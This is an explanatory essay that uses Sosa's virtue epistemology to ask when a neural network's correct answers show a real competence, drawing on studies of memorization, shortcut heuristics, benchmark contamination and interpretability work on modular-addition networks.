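# Evidence that a neural network's correct answers manifest a generalizing competence

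## What does it take for a correct answer to manifest a competence?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by its makers. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the answers in the examples. A correct answer from the trained network does not by itself show how the network produced it. The network may have acquired a procedure that works for a whole class of questions, or it may have stored that one answer, matched a surface pattern that happened to fit, or hit on the right output by chance.

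Machine-learning researchers have several kinds of evidence for telling these cases apart. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people, which is when someone deserves credit for being right. Virtue epistemology, a movement in the theory of knowledge that began in the early 1980s, holds that a person deserves credit for a success when one of their abilities produced it. Credit here means attributing the success to the ability rather than to luck or some other cause, and does not imply moral praise.

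Two simple machines show the problem. The first stores a table of 10,000 sums, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Given 55 + 71, it prints the entry in row 55, column 71, which is 126. The second machine, which has no such table, adds the units, 5 and 1, to get 6. It then adds the tens, 5 and 7, to get 12, writes the 2 and carries the 1 into the hundreds. It also prints 126.

The two machines give the same outputs on all 10,000 pairs, but they work differently inside and would behave differently on other inputs. Given 155 + 71, the first machine has no entry to print, while the second works through the columns as before. Faults also affect them differently. If someone changes the entry at row 55, column 71, the first machine gets one sum wrong. If someone disables the carrying step in the second, it gets 6,975 of the 10,000 sums wrong, namely every sum in which some column reaches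 ten. The second machine's answers all depend on the same process, whereas the entries of a table are independent of one another.

The first machine has an ability of a sort, because it reliably finds the right entry, but it does not have the ability to add. Saying anything more exact requires an account of what an ability is and how a success can come from one.

### The archer and the two gusts

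Ernest Sosa, the philosopher whose early papers started virtue epistemology, treats a belief as a kind of performance and compares it to an archer's shot. *Knowing full well* (Sosa, 2008) evaluates a shot in three ways. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill, so that the hit manifests the archer's competence. Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it is competently formed, and apt if it is true because it is competently formed. Sosa considers apt belief the basic grade of knowledge.

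A shot can be both skilful and on target without being apt. In Sosa's example, an arrow leaves the bow well and then meets a gust of wind strong enough to make it miss, but a second gust happens to push it back and it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate, and it is adroit because the arrow's angle, direction and speed at release would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. But the arrow hit because the second gust made up for the first. Sosa notes in a footnote that a shot can manifest the archer's competence without its accuracy doing so, a distinction that matters a good deal for networks. For a success to manifest a competence, it isn't enough to have the competence, exercise it and succeed, because the success has to come from the exercise.

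The same can happen with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* retells a case from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski in which Mary comes home, sees a familiar figure in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the living room. The man in the chair is her husband's brother, who she had no reason to think was in the country. But her husband is also in the room, dozing in another chair out of her sight. Mary formed her belief in a normally trustworthy way, and it is true, yet her ability to recognise her husband does not account for its truth. As with the gusts, good luck cancelled the bad luck that had made the belief liable to be false.

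In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (Marshall, 2016), Sosa traces the idea to a passage on grammar in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says there that a person can produce something grammatical by chance or under someone else's supervision, but that neither makes the person proficient. Proficiency requires that the sentence express the speaker's own knowledge of grammar. The supervised speaker adds to the archer example because the sentence is right because of the supervisor, not by luck. A network that answers correctly because the question gives the answer away is in much the same position.

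None of this depends on whether the target is worth hitting. Sosa imagines a man who draws a large circle in the sand by his feet and shoots at it. Hitting it achieves little, but the shot is still accurate, and a murderer's shot can be excellent as a shot. Likewise, the answer to a sum that interests nobody can be as apt as the proof of a theorem.

The weak point of this approach is the word "because". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics find the whole approach uninformative, since they lack an adequate understanding of what it is to believe something "because of" a virtue. Philosophers have given rival accounts of the relation that credit requires. The example of the two adding machines at least suggests that one should look for the process that actually led to the output and check whether the same process produced the machine's other successes.

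### Seat, shape and situation

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that has "a basis resident in the competent agent", and which would ensure success or make it highly likely in suitably normal conditions. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso 2021) describes how Sosa's later book, *Judgment and Agency* (2015), divides a complete competence into three parts: a seat (the innermost competence), a shape (the agent's overall intrinsic state), and a situation (the external circumstances that success requires).

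Sosa illustrates this with driving, in a passage that Carter quotes in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*. The seat of the competence to drive is in the brain, nervous system and body, and a driver keeps it even while asleep or drunk. A driver who is also awake, sober and alert is in the right shape, and good light and a decent road surface provide the right situation. Carter concludes that a test for the innermost competence, the seat, should ask whether someone would drive reliably enough if in proper shape and properly situated, not how they drive when deprived of oxygen on a slick road. Failure in bad conditions is therefore weak evidence that the seat is missing.

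A success can manifest competence even if the conditions that made it possible could easily have been absent. Sosa describes a hunter who has been drinking and takes a shot in stormy weather. The hunter is almost too drunk to shoot competently, and the wind happens to drop. Sosa counts the shot as apt, although taking it was a foolish risk. In *Replies to My Critics* (Sosa 2010), he takes the same view of perception. A prankster controls the lighting and could as easily have shone red light on a white surface as white light on a red one. A viewer who happens to see the red surface in good light still believes aptly that it is red. By the same principle, a network's correct answer may deserve credit even if a slightly different wording of the question would have produced a wrong one.

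Not everyone accepts the principle as an account of knowledge. The standard objection concerns Henry, who looks at the one real barn in a county full of convincing fakes and believes that it is a barn. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that Henry's belief is apt but that he plainly does not know it is a barn. Others deny that the belief is apt, or hold that Henry does know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which non-philosophers overwhelmingly say that he knows. For the question of credit, whether the belief is apt matters more than whether Henry knows, since a success might be creditable without amounting to knowledge.

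Sosa also told Marshall that a competence shrinks when it loses breadth or reliability. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would almost never miss, but the competence would be unimpressive. High accuracy on a narrow set of inputs therefore shows a small competence at best, and anyone making a claim about a network's ability should specify which inputs the claim covers.

Sosa also holds that a disposition no longer counts as a competence once drugs have enhanced it, and gives the cyclist Lance Armstrong as an example. Carter is uncomfortable with this restriction because, taken strictly, it would deny knowledge to a healthy person who works something out with the help of Modafinil, a drug that improves attention. The restriction does not obviously apply to networks. A sceptic might want to extend it to them, since outside engineering gives a network its entire seat. But enhancement,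 as Carter reads Sosa, means going beyond a normal healthy level of functioning, and a network has no such level before training.

### Four things to establish about a network

Sosa applies his vocabulary to things as well as people. In *Knowing full well* he allows that a bridge performs well by withstanding a storm and a thermostat by keeping a room comfortable. He writes that we credit even a puppet when its good performance flows in the right way from its state and constitution, though he thinks it a stretch to call the puppet an agent. Whether a system without aims or beliefs of its own can perform aptly is a separate dispute. Brogaard, for one, argues in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* that Sosa's higher grades of knowledge require a motivation towards truth. The inquiry into networks depends on the outcome of that dispute.

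Given that condition, Sosa's terms yield four things to establish before crediting a network with a correct answer:

1. The range: the set of inputs over which the network succeeds.
2. The seat: what in the learned weights, and in the computation they carry out, grounds that success.
3. The conditions: the state of the network and the surroundings under which the seat should deliver success, and whether they held on this occasion. Sosa's shape and situation both belong here.
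4. The manifestation: whether that seat produced this particular answer.

The checklist is an editorial arrangement of Sosa's terms, and Sosa himself gives no such list.

For a network, shape might include whether all its parts are running as they did at the end of training. Situation might include whether the question is in a notation the network has encountered before. The situation condition is open to abuse, because a defender can excuse any failure by calling the conditions abnormal. Failures on altered versions of familiar tasks test that excuse most severely.

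The fourth item does not follow from the other three. Suppose an engineer, to save time, has the second adding machine first check a short list of stored sums that includes 55 + 71. The machine succeeds on every pair, it contains a working adder, and nothing is wrong with its state or surroundings. Yet when it prints 126 for 55 + 71, the answer comes from the list, and the adder has not run. Networks can be like this, since training may leave several mechanisms that bear on the same question.

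### What is inside a network, and how researchers intervene on it

Suppose a researcher trains a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, the researcher uses 3,000 as training data and holds back 7,000 as test data. Correct answers on the test pairs would show generalization, which means success on inputs that were not in the training data.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The network turns an input into lists of numbers, multiplies these by weights, adds up the results and passes them through simple functions, layer after layer. At the end come the logits, which are raw scores, one for each possible answer. Here there are 199 of them, for the sums from 0 to 198. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of answer a, then

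p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers b. Only the gaps between logits matter. If the logit for 126 exceeds the logit for 116 by 2, the network gives 126 about 7.4 times the probability of 116, because exp(2) is about 7.4.

The loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. For a single pair it is usually −ln p(correct answer), which is about 0.69 when the right answer has probability 0.5 and about 0.01 when it has probability 0.99. Each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on the training data, and training repeats this step thousands of times. Many researchers add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight that does nothing to lower the loss then drifts towards zero, and among solutions that fit the data equally well, weight decay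 favours those with smaller weights.

The loss depends only on the network's outputs. If the network gives 126 the same probability, the loss is the same whether it retrieves a stored answer or computes one. So a low training loss doesn't indicate which process training has produced, and there is no reason to assume it is the one a mathematician would have chosen.

Most of today's language models are transformers, as are many of the small networks that researchers train for study. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks such as a word or a number, and processes it with two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions. In "55 + 71 =", the model has to produce the answer at the equals sign, and attention can bring in information from the positions of the 55 and the 71. Each attention layer contains several units, called heads, that do this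 separately. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers at its position and applies a simple function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input while the weights stay fixed.

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks call a subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task a "circuit". A circuit for addition might consist of a few attention heads that bring the two numbers together and a group of neurons that combine them. Such a circuit is the natural place to look for a competence. To find one, researchers intervene on the network rather than only observing which neurons are active, because a neuron can be active during a task and contribute nothing to the answer.

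Ablation removes or neutralizes a component, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If the network then fails at addition but still does other things well, its addition depended on that component. Disabling the carrying step in the second adding machine was an ablation.

Activation patching makes a more specific change. The researcher records the network's activations on 55 + 31, then runs the network on 55 + 71 with one component's activations replaced by the recorded ones. If the logit for 126 is lower and the logit for 86 is higher than in an unpatched run on 55 + 71, that component carried information about the second number that affected the answer. Because patching measures the effect on one answer to one input, it bears on both the second and fourth items of the checklist.

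Carter considers the idea that a believer is not responsible for a success that would have come about however one altered the facts about the believer's abilities. The idea fits the case of a benevolent demon who simply implants a true belief. But suppose the demon would step in only if the believer were about to go wrong, and the believer gets it right unaided. The believer still seems responsible for the success, even though it would have come about either way. Networks can have similar backups. When a researcher ablates one component, a second may take over its work, so an answer that survives the ablation doesn't show that the first component played no part in producing it originally. Losing the answer does show that it depended on the ablated component.

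### Memorization, heuristics and algorithms

Three kinds of process could lead a network to answer 126. One is memorization, which means storing particular training items without a rule that covers unseen ones. A network that has memorized "55 + 71 = 126" can reproduce that sum, but the stored item doesn't help it with 56 + 71.

A heuristic is a rule of limited scope that favours some answers when the input fits a pattern. For example, a number ending in 5 plus a number ending in 1 gives a number ending in 6. This rule is true, and it applies to pairs that were never in the training data, but for 55 + 71 it favours 116 and 136 as much as 126. Suppose the network also has a rough size rule that a number in the fifties plus a number in the seventies comes to between 120 and 138. Together, the two rules leave 126 and 136 as candidates. A network that picked between them at random would be right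 half the time, and its correct answers would be due partly to the rules and partly to luck.

An algorithm is a procedure whose steps give the right answer for every input in a stated domain. Column addition with carrying is an algorithm for whole numbers of any length. The first machine's table also gives the right answer for every pair from 0 to 99. If those pairs were the whole domain, looking up the entry would meet the definition too, and only the internal process would distinguish it from adding. Storage and a general procedure differ in behaviour only on inputs that the store does not contain, so researchers who train networks on arithmetic hold some pairs back.

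## Why can test scores alone not show competence?

A test score counts correct answers, so a test on pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 cannot distinguish a table of sums from a machine that adds column by column, although one looks up its answers and the other calculates them. Testing a wider range would not always reveal the difference. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass even the widest test.

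### A machine that stores every conversation

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. They continue this way until the hour is up.

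Block's machine has a list of sensible replies to anything a judge might type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so his brilliant moves are not evidence that he is brilliant.

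Block's machine would give sensible answers to every question the judge could have asked, including those the judge didn't ask. So even a complete record of what a system would do on every possible test of that length isn't enough to establish whether the system is intelligent, because that depends partly on how it produces its answers. Block doesn't require intelligent systems to work the way people do. He concludes only that at least one way of producing the answers doesn't count as intelligent. He is writing about intelligence in general, but the point also applies to single tasks such as addition.

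An obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, guesses that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. The machine would then have to store (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That reply seems right for his purpose, but it is much less help to someone who suspects that an actual network is such a machine. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds only 1.6 × 10^13 bits, far too few to store that many strings.

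In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines someone who cannot add sitting in a room and receiving lists of twenty 10-digit numbers to sum. Book A has an entry for every possible list, giving its sum, so it needs 10^200 entries and cannot exist. If it held only 10^20 of them, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10^180. Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and procedures for using the table to add up a column and carry to the next. Levesque claims that a person who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even without realizing that the marks are numbers. Book B also contains a small lookup table, so finding some stored items inside a network does not count against its having a competence, which depends on what the rest of the network does with those items.

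So a full table is not a serious explanation of success on random draws from a huge domain. But Block also describes a simpler machine. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks. He has in mind the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which posed as a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning a stock reply. This simpler machine is the real worry with networks, because a network can score well with answers to only the questions on the test, and test writers rarely draw at random from everything they could ask. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating the idea that a language model is merely Block's machine as a null hypothesis to be refuted with evidence, and they think the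 evidence does refute it.

### Scores that are too high

The least informative score is the one on the training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017) took 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. Nothing in a picture then indicated its label, so there was no rule to learn. A network of a standard design still learned to give the assigned label for 100% of the training pictures, but on new pictures it did no better than chance, which is 10%. The same design trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, but it classified more than 85% of the new pictures correctly. Only the scores on new pictures distinguished the two networks. The experiment shows how much a network *can* store, but not that a network trained on true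 labels stores them all, and the second network's success on new pictures suggests that it did not.

Testing a model on unseen items does not rule out a shortcut that also works on those items. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, the standard training set for this task, the first sentence contained every word of the second in 2,419 pairs. It implied the second in 2,158 of them and did not in 261. A model that followed the rule of answering "implies" whenever the words overlapped in this way would therefore be right in 89% of these cases. The paper then introduces 30,000 new pairs, half of which break the rule. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains all the words of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it.

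BERT, a Google language model that was then among the strongest, had scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On the new pairs, it did very well where word overlap gave the right answer. Where overlap gave the wrong answer, BERT and three other models scored far below 50%. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so scores this low point to a heuristic that pushes the answers the wrong way. BERT's correct answers on the pairs where overlap gave the right answer were therefore poor evidence that it could work out who paid whom.

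A language model's training text may also contain the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. The simplest way to check for it is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Human writers, working without language models, produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones in difficulty and number of steps. Some models lost up to 8 percentage points, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to lose more. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Even the models that lost the most could still solve many of the new problems, so the leaked questions had made a real ability look greater than it was.

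Contamination can be much heavier than that. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems. The model completed more than half of the questions exactly as published. It completed none of the questions in a set compiled after its release. A high MATH-500 score from this model is hard to interpret because readers can't tell which answers the model worked out. However, the finding covers only one family of models and one set of problems, so we can infer little from it about how much leaks affect other scores.

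In a more recent experiment, *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) used new questions outside mathematics. They asked 115 people and four models whether someone had broken a rule, in cases where the rule's wording and its purpose could support different answers. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance, and a blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog. Each model was run 240 separate times. Each person and each run saw either 16 published cases or 16 matched cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training had ended. Wording and purpose both influenced the judgements of humans and models on both sets. The humans also gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases, which nobody had predicted, and all four models shifted in the same direction.

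Stored answers to the published cases cannot explain that shift by themselves. But the new cases closely resemble the old ones (a naughty monkey becomes a squawking parrot), so a model that had read the originals could produce part of the shift by relying on that resemblance. Agreeing with people also doesn't make a model's answers correct.

### Scores that are too low

Low scores can also be misread. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Most English speakers stumble over "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". The usual explanation is that they know the rule for putting one clause inside another but run out of memory while applying it. With a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the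 rat died. Chomsky treats competence as a body of knowledge and Sosa treats it as a disposition to succeed, but both accept that someone can fail under bad conditions without lacking the ability.

Distinguishing an ability from its exercise requires assumptions about internal mechanisms, as Block points out in answering an objection. The objector says that people, unlike Block's machine, could keep up a sensible conversation forever if not for boredom, limited memory and death. Block grants that this is probably true, but the claim separates the mechanisms that process language from memory and motivation, which is already a theory about what goes on inside. Likewise, anyone who says that a network has an ability but something got in the way is making a claim about the mechanism behind the ability and the conditions it needs to work. That claim needs evidence, and the most direct evidence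 comes from removing the supposed obstacle and testing again.

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist who studies vision, applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a difference in scores shows a difference in ability only if both sides faced comparable constraints. For example, some images look like noise or abstract patterns to people, yet a network confidently labels them as objects. People rarely name the same object when they can answer freely, but the network is limited to a fixed list of labels. When people also have to choose between given labels, they pick the network's label more often than chance would predict. Part of the apparent difference between people and the network therefore came from how researchers asked the question.

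Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf extended this argument to language models in a 2024 paper on anthropocentric bias. They describe the mistake of overlooking incidental obstacles that can make a model fail at a task it is competent to do, and the mistake of dismissing a model's successful strategy because people do the task differently. Nunes and colleagues told models to answer under time pressure, and some of the models ignored the instruction. Such an instruction gives people less time to think but takes nothing away from a model, so a scoring scheme that rewarded resemblance to people would have marked those models down for no good reason.

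Andrew Lampinen's *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024) describes an ability that the first test missed. Earlier researchers had found that language models handled sentences with clauses inside clauses less reliably than people did. Lampinen noticed that the people in those experiments had received instructions and considerable training on the task, while the models had received neither. When he put a few examples before the test sentences, much less material than the people had received, large models did better than the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples seem more likely to have clarified the task than to have taught the models the rule, because the improvement persisted when Lampinen changed the vocabulary and sentence structures in the examples. However, it is hard to rule out entirely that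 the models learned the rule from them.

### What an ordinary held-out test establishes

None of this makes ordinary tests worthless. Suppose a researcher draws n questions independently from some source, and nobody has used them to train or select the network. Let p be the share of all questions from that source that the network would get right, and q the share it gets right on the test. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

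P(|q − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 questions, the test score will be within 4.3 percentage points of the network's true accuracy on questions from the same source at least 95% of the time. The inequality supports conclusions only about further samples from that source. It doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so it holds equally for a table, a heuristic and an algorithm. BERT's 84% was a good estimate of how it would do on more questions like MNLI's. Contamination is a worse problem because it breaks the assumption that the questions are new to the network.

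A researcher can add test cases for which the rival explanations predict different answers. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its makers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games, then tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of the sequences in its training data could not do.

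A system that matches new inputs to similar stored ones might do better than one that needs exact matches. Yetman considers a translator that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton*, so when it meets the new word "kitty", it finds a good match and reasonably gives *chaton* again. Yetman argues that such a system already uses internal representations of its input. That may answer Yetman's question, which is whether language models have representations, but it doesn't make the system a competent translator. If "mitten" were also new to it, it would translate that as *chaton* too, since "mitten" shares even more letter pairs with "kitten" than "kitty" does. A test that included "kitty" but not "mitten" would miss this fault.

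Testers can only include the cases they think of. The alternative is to look inside the network for the basis of the competence, by working out what the weights compute and intervening to check that the answers depend on it. Teachers don't require this of a student who passes an exam, and people disagree about whether it is fair to require it of a network. It is also hard to do for a large language model, though researchers have recovered the procedure in detail in small networks trained on a single kind of arithmetic problem.

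## What does a network trained on modular addition compute?

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 makes 1, because the count starts again after 12. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 makes 13 rather than 126. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, so a researcher can test a network on every one.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer on 30% of these pairs. Each input consisted of two numbers and an equals sign. Each of the 113 numbers was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55. By the end of training, the network answered nearly 100% of the held-out pairs correctly.

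A stored list of the training pairs could not do this, even combined with the rule that order doesn't matter in addition. A network that had stored 71 + 55 could then answer 55 + 71, but only about 30% of the held-out pairs appear in the training data with their numbers reversed. The network must have learned something more general, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was from the weights.

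### Adding by rotation

The network turns each number a into the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 1/113 of a turn apart, as on a clock with 113 hours. At frequency 14, they are 14/113 of a turn apart, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle 14 times.

The network learns a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of that token's place on the circle, for several frequencies. The later layers of this network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

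The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the school formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding angles automatically reduces the sum modulo 113, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. At frequency 14, for example, the angle for 55 is 293.1° and the angle for 71 is 286.7°. They add up to 579.8°, which is one full turn plus 219.8°, the angle for 13, and 13 is 55 + 71 modulo 113.

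Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c from 0 to 112:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

At each of the five frequencies, c scores 1 if it is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these five scores.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by a tiny margin. At frequency 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998. A higher frequency separates neighbours but brings other numbers close together. At frequency 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so 5 and 21, which are eight away from 13, also score 0.998. At frequency 35, those two score −0.990. Adding the scores from several frequencies keeps the right answer's total high and cancels most of the others. With equal weights, a slight simplification of the trained network, the sums for 55 +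 71 are as follows.

| Frequency | Score of 13 (correct) | Score of 12 | Score of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 29, which ties with 110, so the right answer wins by a wide margin.

### The evidence that the network works this way

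The Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues first noticed that only six of these frequencies had any appreciable size in the network's embedding weights. If training had scattered the tokens haphazardly, all 56 would have appeared. The later layers used five of the six.

The network might not use the regular weights to produce its answers, so the researchers also checked the later steps. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduced the map from the MLP neurons to the logits with an error under 0.55% of the map's size. The functions cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activity that fed into those patterns. The scoring formula, with one fitted weight per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

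A third check examined individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had more than 85% of their variance explained by simple products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 with the values from those formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

The ablations are the strongest evidence, because they could easily have had the opposite result. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, and removing all of them reduced performance to chance. Removing everything *except* the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The researchers then ran a similar test on the MLP's activity. Keeping only the part that fed into the ten patterns halved the loss, while keeping only the rest raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers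 the same probability. The improvements are tiny in absolute terms, since the network already gave the right answers a probability of almost 1, but they suggest that the rest of the network's contents slightly reduced its accuracy.

A complete table of sums would not depend on five frequencies the way the trained network does. Suppose a table gives the right answer a logit of 1 and every other answer 0. Its Fourier transform contains all 56 frequencies equally. Removing five of them would lower the right answer's logit to about 0.91 and leave the others near 0, so the table would still get every sum right. The trained network's dependence on five frequencies is therefore evidence about how it arrives at its answers.

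Four more networks that started from different random weights showed the same pattern, each with its own three or four key frequencies. The description fit less well for another network, which was trained on 80% of the pairs and used only two key frequencies. The scoring formula explained 64% of the variance in that network's logits.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and showed that training can also produce others. They used a modulus of 59 and varied the attention layer. In an ordinary transformer, attention multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input, so it is well suited to multiplying a's coordinates by b's. In one version, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so the layer could only average the two inputs.

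The resulting network still reached perfect accuracy, using a method called the Pizza. It finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling 4 gives the sum, 8. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, and doubling 10 gives 20, which is also 8 on the clock. Opposite directions therefore stand for the same answer, so the circle divides into pairs of opposite slices, one pair for each answer.

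The method has a weakness when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The weakness appears in the Pizza's score for a candidate c,

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the failures came at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. Three circles together reached 91.4%. A single circle in this network is closer to a heuristic, reliable for some pairs and hopeless for others. If the network has a competence, it belongs to the circles together, since the pairs that defeat one circle are easy for another.

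Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that closely matched circles, and no more than 12% of the deeper ones did. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study. We therefore can't tell which procedure a network uses from a perfect score on modular addition, even on pairs it has never seen.

### What the neurons do

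Both accounts described what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that researchers had checked this step only by running it on every possible input. An explanation of that kind is itself a table of inputs and outputs, and it would not help in a domain with too many inputs to list.

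Yip and colleagues studied networks of the Pizza type. After the averaging step, such a network has the direction of half the sum and needs to double it. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, φ, and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. It then passes its activity on to the candidate answers in a wave shifted by 2φ, twice the angle at its input. The preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, one for each neuron, and the area in question is

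∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

where the integral runs once around the circle and k here includes the factor 2π/59. The right-hand side is the score the network needs.

In the main network, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the true area. From the weights alone, without running the network on every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This bound is loose, but they could not have proved any bound from a description unrelated to how the network works. They also trained 150 more Pizza networks, and the account covers most, but not all, of the 151. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output, and the rectangles were usually accurate to within 10%.

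### Permutations, multiplication and a common template

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single method for a large family of tasks, including modular addition, that require combining two elements of a mathematical group. One such group consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where doing one rearrangement after another always gives a third. The network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which makes the Clock a special case. Chughtai and colleagues found that two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on rearrangements, and their ablations had the predicted effects.

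In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied the same task and described the solution differently. Sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they send the first object gives five sets of 24, called cosets. Stander and colleagues argue that the network's circuits work with sets like these instead of multiplying matrices. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say this result refutes the claim that one matrix method covers all such tasks.

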